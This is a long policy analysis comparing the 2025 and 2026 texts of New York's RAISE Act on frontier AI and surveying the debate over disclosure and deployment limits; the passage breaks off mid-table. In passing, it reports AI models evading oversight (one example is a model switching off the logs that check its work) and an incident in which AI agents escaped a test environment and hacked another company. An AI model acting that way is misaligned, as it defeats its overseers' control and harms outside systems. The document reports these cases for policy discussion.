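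The 2025 text seems to have been in force until Hochul signed the amendments, because the postponement to January 1, 2027 took effect only on signing and the bill has no clause making it retroactive. Its drafters apparently expected to finish in time, since they wrote that the new article would take effect on the same date as the 2025 law, but that date had passed by March 27. The better reading is that both now take effect on the rewritten date, which the state is also using for registration, though someone could argue that the new article applied immediately.

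Hardly anyone seems to have remarked on the gap. The clearest statement of it is an entry in a policy database, Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)*, which lists the 2025 text as in force on March 19. Another entry in the same database, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the amended text as entering into force that day with a grace period, although Hochul had not yet signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the signing date and the new effective date but doesn't mention March 19. Many readers had probably never heard of the earlier date, because news reports such as CIO Dive's were already giving January 1, 2027 in December, when the signed text still had the act taking effect after ninety days.

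The gap probably made no practical difference. Every duty in the 2025 text legally applied to a large developer that released a new frontier model in New York during those eight days. But companies knew the repeal was coming, and there is no sign that the attorney general tried to enforce a law that both houses had already voted to replace.

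## What the 2026 text asks of a developer's mitigations

The main duty in the 2026 text falls on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Section 1421, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework.

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) counts as a framework any "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It drops the 2025 text's condition that the protections would appropriately reduce the risk. A plan that did nothing about a risk would probably fail this definition, since a framework has to mitigate something, but a plan that reduced the risk slightly would pass.

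### The ten matters in a framework

The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles each of these:

- (a) building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
- (b) setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- (c) applying mitigations, based on the results of those assessments
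- (d) reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
- (e) using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations
- (f) updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
- (g) securing unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer, by insiders or outsiders
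- (h) identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- (i) running the company so that staff carry out these processes
- (j) assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

All ten are activities, and the Act does not set a level of safety that any of them must achieve. Two developers could comply with item (b) while setting very different thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One might choose the point at which a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Another might set a much lower threshold, at a model that saves a trained virologist a month of work. This choice also affects item (c), because the mitigations follow from the assessments. If a company sets a high threshold and its model stays below it, the framework may not call for any mitigation.

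The Act does not list the mitigations that would satisfy item (c). A developer might write that it will filter the answers of models above its first threshold and offer models above its second only to vetted customers. It might instead write that it will monitor how people use the model and ban those who misuse it. Either account would satisfy item (c) if it were detailed enough. The developer decides how well the filter or the monitoring has to work.

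Item (d) comes closest to the old deployment limit, because it connects the "adequacy of mitigations" with the decision to deploy. It has some force, since a company that looked at its test results only after a release could not truthfully describe the review as part of its decision. But the company decides what counts as adequate, and the Act does not stop it from releasing a model whose mitigations it finds inadequate, if its framework allows that. A framework might let executives weigh the risk against the model's benefits, or consider that a competitor has already released something just as dangerous.

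The same review applies before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house. The Act does not define "extensively", so the developer must decide whether, say, fifty engineers using a model for a month counts.

Item (e) is all that remains of the yearly independent audit. Lawmakers cut the audit before the June 2025 vote, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the cut to the amendment. The developer now chooses the third parties, what they may examine and when. It probably has to use them for something, since it must describe in detail how it handles using them, which would be hard if it never did. This is uncertain, though, because a separate provision requires the developer to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" with a new model, and that extent could be zero.

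Item (j) covers the danger from a developer's own use of its models. A model that writes code for the developer might, for instance, switch off the logs that staff rely on to check its work. The developer has to explain how it would look for and respond to such behaviour, but does not have to promise to stop using the model.

The list includes some things that the 2025 text did not require of a protocol, such as setting capability thresholds and discussing outside evaluators. Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk than the protocol did. That is true of the range of subjects, but the 2025 text also set a standard for the subjects it covered. A protocol's cybersecurity measures, for instance, had to reduce the risk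 appropriately, whereas item (g) requires only that the company describe its practices.

The largest developers were publishing frameworks of this kind before any state required them, as the legislature acknowledged in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The legislature also found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. For a company that already had a framework, the main changes are that it can no longer drop the framework and can be fined for not following it.

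### "Approaches" in California, "handles" in New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists the same ten items in almost the same words. The difference, which the sponsors negotiated in December, is that a Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" the items, while a New York framework describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

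In their New York State Senate press release, the sponsors count this as an advantage over California's law, but lawyers who advise developers have been less impressed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper told Cybersecurity Law Report that a framework "may not look any different" without the words "in detail".

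The wording could still matter if the attorney general sued, because New York can fine a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a statement of general principles would probably not qualify. Most large developers will presumably publish one framework for both states, so Californians would get the extra detail too.

But a framework can be detailed and still lax. A company that explained at length how its weak filter works would satisfy New York's wording better than one that promised excellent protection in two sentences.

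New York also left out one California provision encouraging developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The loss is small because California's text says developers are not required to do so.

### The two texts side by side

The table sets out the main differences between the 2025 text and its replacement.

| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards duty | Implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | None. Large developers describe how they handle mitigations and follow the description |
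| Deployment limit | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
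| Meaning of "deploy" | Using a model, or making it foreseeably available to others, except for development, evaluation or legal compliance | Making a model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation |
| Incident trigger | Known critical harm, or a theft, control failure or similar event that gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model's deception of its developer that shows materially increased risk |
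| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and kept for five years after deployment ends | No such duty. Large developers publish summaries of assessments and results |
| Redactions | Allowed for safety, trade secrets, privacy and confidentiality. Officials could request a nearly complete copy | Allowed for safety, trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and legal duties. The developer must explain them and keep the full copy for five years |
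| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, for breaking any duty in section 1421 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for four kinds of failure by large developers |
| Injunctions | The attorney general could seek them | Not in the Act |

The harm threshold is the only row where the new text looks clearly stricter, because 51 deaths are now enough to meet it. But the threshold now determines which risks a developer has to write about, whereas in the 2025 text it helped determine which models a developer could not deploy. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which, according to Borgia, lets companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage.

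The changes in the rows on test records and redactions affect what the state can find out. The 2026 text drops the officials' express right to a nearly complete copy, so they may see only what the public sees unless they write a rule or open an investigation. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster told Cybersecurity Law Report that she expected frameworks to be heavily redacted. However, a developer must now tell the public what it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

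The 2026 text has no injunction clause, but the attorney general may still be able to seek a court order under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business. The 2026 text leaves remedies under other laws intact. Another article of the General Business Law states that repeated violations count as "persistent fraud or illegality" under section 63(12). The RAISE Act doesn't, so the attorney general would have to argue that repeated violations of the Act qualify. Even then, a court could enforce only the duties in the Act. It might order a company to publish its framework or to follow it, but could not order it under the Act to withhold a model merely because the risk was unreasonable.

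### Models below the computing threshold

It is less certain now than when the legislature chose the threshold how much of this applies to the models people use. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what models can do.

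The 2026 text counts later stages of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training, as Cooley points out. This does not seem to fix the problem with the threshold here. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on X that Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages.

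Anthropic could still be a large frontier developer, since training one model above the computing threshold is enough, and "most" means that its strongest models may have crossed it. But the framework has to cover only a company's frontier models, and only those models need transparency reports. Anthropic may publish safety documents for its other models, but the Act would not require them. The 2025 text had the same threshold, so it would not have covered these models either, except any that fell under its rule on distilled models.

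### Transparency reports

The framework describes a developer's methods in general. The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an existing one, by the time it deploys that model.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to disclose its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could take nearly all of this from a product page, and none of it concerns catastrophic risk.

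Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

These summaries are the most useful thing the 2026 text gives outsiders. Unlike the 2025 text, it requires a large developer whose model does badly on a test to disclose a summary of the result, subject to redactions. But the developer does not have to run any particular test, and it can publish a bad result when it releases the model, leaving outsiders no time to object beforehand.

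### False statements

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

This ban is stricter than the 2025 text in two respects. The 2025 text forbade only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading, while the new ban does not require knowledge. A chief executive who honestly believed that a filter was unbreakable, but had never looked at the test results, would not qualify for the exception because the belief was not reasonable. The new ban also covers interviews, advertisements and social media posts, whereas the 2025 text covered only statements in or about the documents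 the Act required. However, the 2025 text expressly covered omissions and the new one does not. If a company left a bad result out of its transparency report, the attorney general would have to show that the omission made the rest of the report misleading, or that the report was incomplete.

The ban has a gap for smaller companies, as Davis Polk (2026) notes. It applies to all frontier developers, but the penalties do not. In the New York State Senate's *Violations*, the attorney general can seek fines from a large frontier developer for any of four failures:

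- not publishing or sending a compliant document that the Act requires
- making a statement that breaks the ban
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not complying with its own framework

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could do the first three without facing a fine under the Act. The fourth would not arise, because the developer does not need a framework.

### Registration

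The 2026 text does restrict deployment in one way. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the Act. The 2025 text's pre-release duties began at deployment, but this rule also covers models still in training.

The statement identifies the company and does not cover the safety of its models. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires it to include the developer's names, main address, New York offices and owners, and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only those who own at least half. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the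 information changes materially.

The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The state can also recover any unpaid share of the costs.

The filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will publish a list of registered companies. On November 17, 2026, a week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

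### Models that stay inside the company

The 2026 text no longer counts a company's own use of a model as deployment, so a model used only within the company needs no transparency report, and the public may never learn that it exists.

This has become more pressing since Hochul signed the amendment. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

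Mills also mentioned that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If that version is above the computing threshold, this use would probably have been a deployment under the 2025 text, and so subject to the safeguards duty and the deployment limit, although Anthropic could have argued that it was evaluating the model. Under the 2026 text it is not a deployment, because publishing a proof does not make the model available to anybody.

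Some of the new text's requirements still apply to internal use. Items (d) and (j) require the framework to cover it, and the ban on false statements and the duty to report incidents also apply. Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The 2025 text required no regular reports of this kind, so the state has gained information about internal models but lost the power to forbid a dangerous use of them.

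How much information DIGIT gains depends partly on the developers. The Act does not say how many assessments they must carry out, and a summary can cover only those they have done. Developers can also ask for a different timetable, but DIGIT has to agree to it, whereas in California a developer can set its own reasonable schedule and inform the state. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider seeking an agreement to report less often.

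The summaries are confidential and exempt from New York's freedom of information law. DIGIT may pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. If a summary showed that a company was using a model it could not control, the attorney general could check whether the company was following its framework. The Act gives neither office the power to order the company to stop using the model.

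### A model that helps make a pathogen

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by both texts finds that its new model can give expert-level help with making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The developer adds a filter, and testers try to get past it 100 times by disguising their questions. They get dangerous answers 8 times. The developer wants to release the model anyway.

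An attacker can try more than once, so even a failure rate of 8% can leave a large chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a trick that works can reuse it or post it online. But the company may notice a user who keeps trying and close the account.

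The 2025 text would have required test records, a published protocol and appropriate safeguards, and would have forbidden the release if the risk was still unreasonable. It set no acceptable failure rate. Whether the risk was unreasonable would have depended on how much the 8 dangerous answers helped, who would have access to the model and whether an attack was a "probable consequence" of releasing it. If the risk was unreasonable, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and asked a court to block the release.

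Under the 2026 text, the developer first has to decide whether this is a catastrophic risk, and it almost certainly is. The definition excludes information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, so the availability of the same information from a rival's chatbot would not exempt the developer. Whether the developer can release the model then depends on the framework it wrote. If it promised not to release such a model until the filter stopped at least 95 of 100 attacks, releasing it now would break the framework, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If it instead promised that senior managers would review the results and weigh them against the model's benefits, they could do so and release the model the same day.

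In both cases the developer must publish a summary of the assessment and its results. It may leave out the tricks that worked, since publishing them would help attackers, but it must explain the omission. It cannot claim that the filter is reliable while ignoring the 8 failures. Publishing an honest summary satisfies this part of the Act, even if the results are alarming.

The attorney general might then turn to the bill's findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding creates no obligation, though it sounds like the old safeguards duty. The findings are outside the article that developers must obey, and no section of that article repeats the phrase. Carelessness is also not among the four failures that carry a fine. At most, a court might use the finding to interpret an unclear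 provision.

The texts would also differ after the release. If a researcher published a trick two weeks later that got past the filter nearly every time, the developer could well have had to report it under the 2025 text as a failure of its controls. Borgia complained that that text's wording might cover even a very small increase in risk. Under the 2026 text, the developer would have no incident to report, because nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

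The smallest company that can be fined has just over $500 million in yearly revenue. Its maximum fine is about 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation and 0.6% for each later one, compared with 2% and 6% under the 2025 maximums. These percentages are lower for larger companies. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million, the current maximum for a later violation, in less than three hours. It takes in $30 million, the 2025 maximum, in a little over a day.

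## The main views of the change

People disagree about what New York should be able to do about the developer with the leaky filter. Some think the state should have kept the power to stop the release. Hochul and several policy researchers would rather the developer publish the failures, at least until someone knows how to measure the risk. The Act's sponsors lost the deployment limit but say the law still holds the developer to what it promised. The White House and parts of the industry think New York should never have been the one to decide.

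### The deployment limit as the substance of the Act

Critics of the amendment point to cases like that one, in which a developer can lawfully publish a failed test and release the model anyway. They argue that the law should regulate the release itself, because most of the people a biological weapon might kill are not the developer's customers and cannot protect themselves by choosing another product, as a car buyer can.

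The argument is stronger because California already had a disclosure law. Lapowsky contrasted SB 53 with privacy laws, which the technology industry has also pushed states to copy from one another. A state's privacy law protects only its own residents, so even a weak copy gives another state's residents some rights. SB 53 regulates the developers themselves, and New Yorkers could already read whatever it made them publish. A copy mainly adds a second attorney general who can punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that California's law, which "was always meant to be a floor", would "suddenly become the ceiling".

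The sponsors then won their changes to Hochul's draft. Even so, Berman and Oberfield (2025), two partners at a New York law firm, wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the law "does not advance substantively further" than California's, and called the fines modest.

Lapowsky's sources were anonymous. Some of the clearest statements from named groups concern federal legislation with the same gap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, leaves the decision to release a seriously threatening model "in the hands of the developers". In September 2026, ARI, Encode AI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they ask for binding government standards and warn that transparency "will continue to fall short" without them. Their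 complaint that companies control how much they voluntarily disclose applies less to New York, where disclosure is compulsory, but the complaint that companies write their own safety rules applies fully.

In StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), Ben Snyder of Encode AI, one of these groups, cited an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning platform. Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. The incident is good evidence for outside oversight but weaker evidence for the deployment limit, because the 2025 text did not count testing a model as deploying it. However, that text would probably have required a report of the escape as autonomous behaviour that no user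 had requested.

The sponsors did not present the limit as the main part of their bill. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), issued on the day Newsom signed SB 53, they wrote that the RAISE Act, like California's law, did "a simple, crucial thing" by making sure that developers "have a plan". California's law has no ban on deployment. The sponsors may have wanted their bill to look moderate while Hochul was deciding, but the critics are describing the limit's legal effect, which was larger than its role in the campaign for the bill.

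### Disclosure while the science is young

In her signing message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the 2025 text lacked "adequate specificity" and promised frameworks with "standardized criteria" instead. A company can much more easily tell whether it has described its capability thresholds than whether a court would consider 8 dangerous answers in 100 an unreasonable risk.

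John Bailey made a different case for disclosure in the American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 comparison of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A law that required a particular filter, for example, might keep developers using it long after attackers had learned to get around it. Bailey says mandated transparency also holds developers to their safety commitments.

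Bailey's point alone is a weak objection to the deployment limit, which prescribed no method and would have applied to future models too. Hochul's complaint was nearly the opposite, that the bill gave companies too little guidance. Together, the two objections are harder for supporters of conduct rules to answer, because the detail a company needs to follow a rule may also make the rule go out of date quickly. With disclosure, each developer supplies the specifics and can revise them as its models change.

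Defenders of disclosure also expect it to produce the knowledge needed to write better rules. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. Its answer, taken from an earlier report on AI policy in California, is to trust companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but make them disclose evidence that government can check.

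Suppose five developers publish how often their filters stop attacks. Four stop at least 95 attempts in 100, and the fifth stops 60. A legislature could then require every developer to stop at least 90, knowing that this was achievable. In the findings of S8828, New York's legislature complains about inconsistent information, which supports this reasoning.

The example favors disclosure because it assumes that the five developers run the same test, which the 2026 text doesn't require. Someone also has to check the figures, and the 2026 text gives officials less access to developers' full safety documents than the 2025 text did. Ziosi and the other writers accept that the work on checking is unfinished. They say California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". Some contributors have since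 moved to the companies in question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar in the writing group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

Supporters of the original bill answered the case for gathering evidence first by comparing AI with social media. In a November 2025 letter, a coalition that included the Tech Oversight Project (2025) said social media had run unregulated over young people "for over a decade". Evidence about catastrophes may take even longer to arrive than evidence about social media, because the most convincing evidence would be a catastrophe.

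### One standard for two states

Hochul's other reason was uniformity with California. If the 2025 text had survived, a large developer would have had to write a protocol for New York and a framework for California, and track two harm thresholds, two definitions of an incident and two deadlines. The industry association Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

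IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also saw a benefit in having similar laws in two large states. It quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a single federal standard.

The change mainly spared companies duplicate requirements, as New York's rules would hardly have conflicted with California's. A company that reported an incident within 72 hours would also have met California's 15-day deadline, and one that held back a dangerous model would not have broken any California rule. The deployment limit raised a harder problem. If New York had forbidden a model's release, the developer could have blocked users in New York or withheld the model everywhere, in which case New York would have decided for the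 other 49 states.

The 2026 text also allows for a future federal law by letting New York designate a federal rule as equivalent to its own transparency standard. A company that meets the federal rule then meets the state's requirements too (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Some in Congress have taken up the same approach in a proposed federal bill. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and post a frontier AI framework, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

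But uniformity is a reason to match California's law, whatever that law contains. The two states could also have agreed on a deployment limit. New York chose disclosure partly because California had passed a disclosure law first.

### The final law as more than disclosure

After Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors presented the outcome as a success. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores said in a statement quoted by Axios that they had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation.

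The law's supporters mainly argue that it requires developers to follow their safety plans as well as publish them. The sponsors stress this in their press release from the New York State Senate. If a large developer's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model before release, and the company skips the tests to beat a competitor, the attorney general can now seek a fine. The framework therefore limits what the company does, even though the company wrote it. In her announcement, quoted by CIO Dive, Hochul similarly described the law as "holding the biggest developers accountable" for their protocols.

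The sponsors also argue that the law creates a regulator. DIGIT will write rules, publish a yearly report on AI safety and recommend changes to the Act, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. An office with its own staff has to look at what developers disclose, while a legislature that passes a disclosure law and turns to other subjects may never do so.

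It is less clear how much the office can do with what it reads. Spangler's headline refers to the hiring of Marc Gilman, the deputy director, who previously led compliance at an AI security company. Hochul announced the appointment on September 21, 2026, little more than three months before the Act takes effect. The press release also says that the office will "enforce the law", but seeking the largest fines is up to the attorney general.

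Gounardes's boast and the critics' complaint can both be true, because he was comparing New York with other states, while they were comparing the law with the bill the legislature had passed six months earlier.

### No state regulation of frontier models

Leading the Future, the super PAC that set out to defeat Bores, attacked the Act for "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Lapowsky reported that the PAC's leaders also said laws like it would slow American progress and "open the door for China" to lead in AI. President Trump's December 2025 order, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". In September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

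Someone can accept the argument without thinking that New York's law is bad in itself. In the Hoover Institution's podcast episode *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), economics fellow Patrick McLaughlin compares state AI laws to the tolls on the medieval Rhine. Each toll might have been bearable, but a merchant had to pay all of them, and no toll collector had much reason to care about the total. The argument also has a democratic version, which is that New York's legislators answer to New York's voters, but a rule that changes how a company builds its models affects everyone who uses them.

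By copying California, New York made it easier for companies to comply with both states' laws, since one framework will probably satisfy both. It kept a few requirements of its own, including that developers register and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. The American Innovators Network still worried about "small developers", but a small company has no duties under the Act unless it trains a model above the computing threshold, and few can afford to. The argument about China depends on how much the law slows American companies. The largest developers already publish the documents the Act requires, so that requirement probably slows them little, whereas the deployment limit could have stopped a release.

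Some who want states to stay out of AI regulation support a federal law. Londono (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, provided it overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone could therefore oppose New York regulating AI and still want something like its deployment limit in federal law.

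Safety groups fear that Congress will remove the state laws and put little in their place. ARI points out that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while the private market in safety assessments the bill relies on would take years to develop. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the overridden laws would include SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The post adds that the override could survive even if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties.

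Trump's order has not deterred the states so far. Six months after he issued it, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

### How positions moved during 2026

Several people who had settled for disclosure in 2025 wanted more than disclosure by autumn 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other companies.

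In New York, Gounardes changed his position the most. In late October he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0, and he said that "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves". According to StateScoop, the bill would have state-licensed examiners assess developers' safety practices, let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use, and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported that the bill was still in committee in early November. Gounardes's new position is hard to reconcile with the idea that holding companies to their own frameworks is enough. But Bores had described SB 53 as "merely a first step" in December 2025, so the sponsors had always left room for further legislation.

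Hochul has been more tentative, and her steps so far do not require developers to do anything. In September she said the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down an AI system. In November she set up a state research centre to examine, among other things, whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them (CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026)).

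Newsom's change matters more because New York copied its law from his. On November 18 he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency power to shut AI systems down, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If California adopts these proposals, anyone who defended New York's 2026 text because it matched California's will have a reason to support conduct rules in New York.

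Anthropic's position may also have shifted slightly. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) says the company has reportedly shown lawmakers a draft federal bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. Even this narrow bill would give government some power over the models themselves, which the 2026 text does not give New York. The White House has not changed its position on state laws.

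New York's disclosure duties begin in January 2027, so nothing developers file under the Act can have changed these views yet. Gounardes and Wright cited the incidents.

### The questions that divide them

The critics' case depends on whether courts or companies could have applied the words "unreasonable risk". If they could have, Hochul gave up the state's most direct protection against a dangerous release. If not, the rule would not have worked, and she was right to want something more specific. The sponsors' case depends on whether commitments that a company writes for itself bind it, since a company might promise very little, or rewrite a promise shortly before it would have to keep it.

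All sides talk mostly about tests, documents and releases, and less about whether the law affects the methods that make a model safe, such as the training that shapes its behaviour. A ban on deployment might have led developers to improve those methods, and public disclosure might too.

Bailey and the Carnegie writers defend disclosure as a first step, so their view also depends on whether conduct rules follow. The proposals in Albany and Sacramento suggest that they might. In New York, such rules would require a new statute or an ambitious use of DIGIT's rulemaking power, and Congress could override either.

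## Whether a ban on unreasonable risk could have been applied

The 2025 text defined critical harm at length but did not define what made a risk of it "unreasonable". According to the law firm A&O Shearman's client alert, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, the meaning was left to "subsequent regulation or litigation". The bill gave no agency the power to write regulations, so the courts would have had to decide what the word meant.

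### The vagueness objection

Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, asked how a company could know before release whether its model created an unreasonable risk, since the model might have unforeseen abilities and interact unpredictably with other models. Frazier expected companies to protect themselves with ever longer test reports. He argued that the result would be a "liability lottery", because the attorney general's office might have too few experts to judge the reports, and the first judges to interpret the law might misunderstand the technology and set a precedent that later judges felt bound to follow.

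Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, argued in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* that when a model is released, its risks are "largely speculative, diffuse, and unmeasurable". Ebers thought the businesses that adapt and use a model were better placed to judge them. The bill's causation clause partly answered this objection by excluding attacks that were not a probable consequence of the developer's activities, but it did not make the risks easier to measure.

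An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there are no earlier AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate the chance of one. One expert might put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

Hindsight adds to the problem. Suppose ten developers each release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and one of the models causes one. The attorney general sues its developer but not the other nine, who took the same risk, and a judge who has seen the disaster must decide whether a 1 in 1,000 risk was reasonable. Accident law has always had this flaw, but the deployment limit could have reduced it by letting the attorney general sue any of the ten before anything went wrong.

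AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked why a developer that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a "reasonableness" standard. Dropping the audit removed this duplication but left developers with no outsider to tell them beforehand whether they had done enough to meet the standard.

### How courts weigh a precaution

Bores answered that courts apply reasonableness all the time. Doctors, landlords and drivers have to take reasonable care without a statute that tells them how much. New York sends people to prison under similar wording, since its penal law defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". LawAI, a legal think tank, added that the bill imposed no particular safety measure and only required companies "to act reasonably with regard to the risk of large-scale disasters".

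Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, in that case keeping someone aboard, was less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. In *Basso v. Miller* (1976), New York's highest court named the same considerations for landowners: how likely an injury is, how serious it would be, and how hard it is to avoid.

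Suppose a model might cause $1 billion of harm, and a safeguard costs $2 million. If the safeguard lowers the probability of the harm by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an expected $1 million of harm (0.001 × $1 billion). That is less than the safeguard costs, so a developer may reasonably leave it out. If it lowers the probability by 0.3 points, it prevents an expected $3 million of harm, and leaving it out is unreasonable. At 0.2 points, the expected harm prevented equals the safeguard's cost.

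The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Estimated reduction in probability | Expected harm prevented | If the true reduction is ten times larger | If it is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
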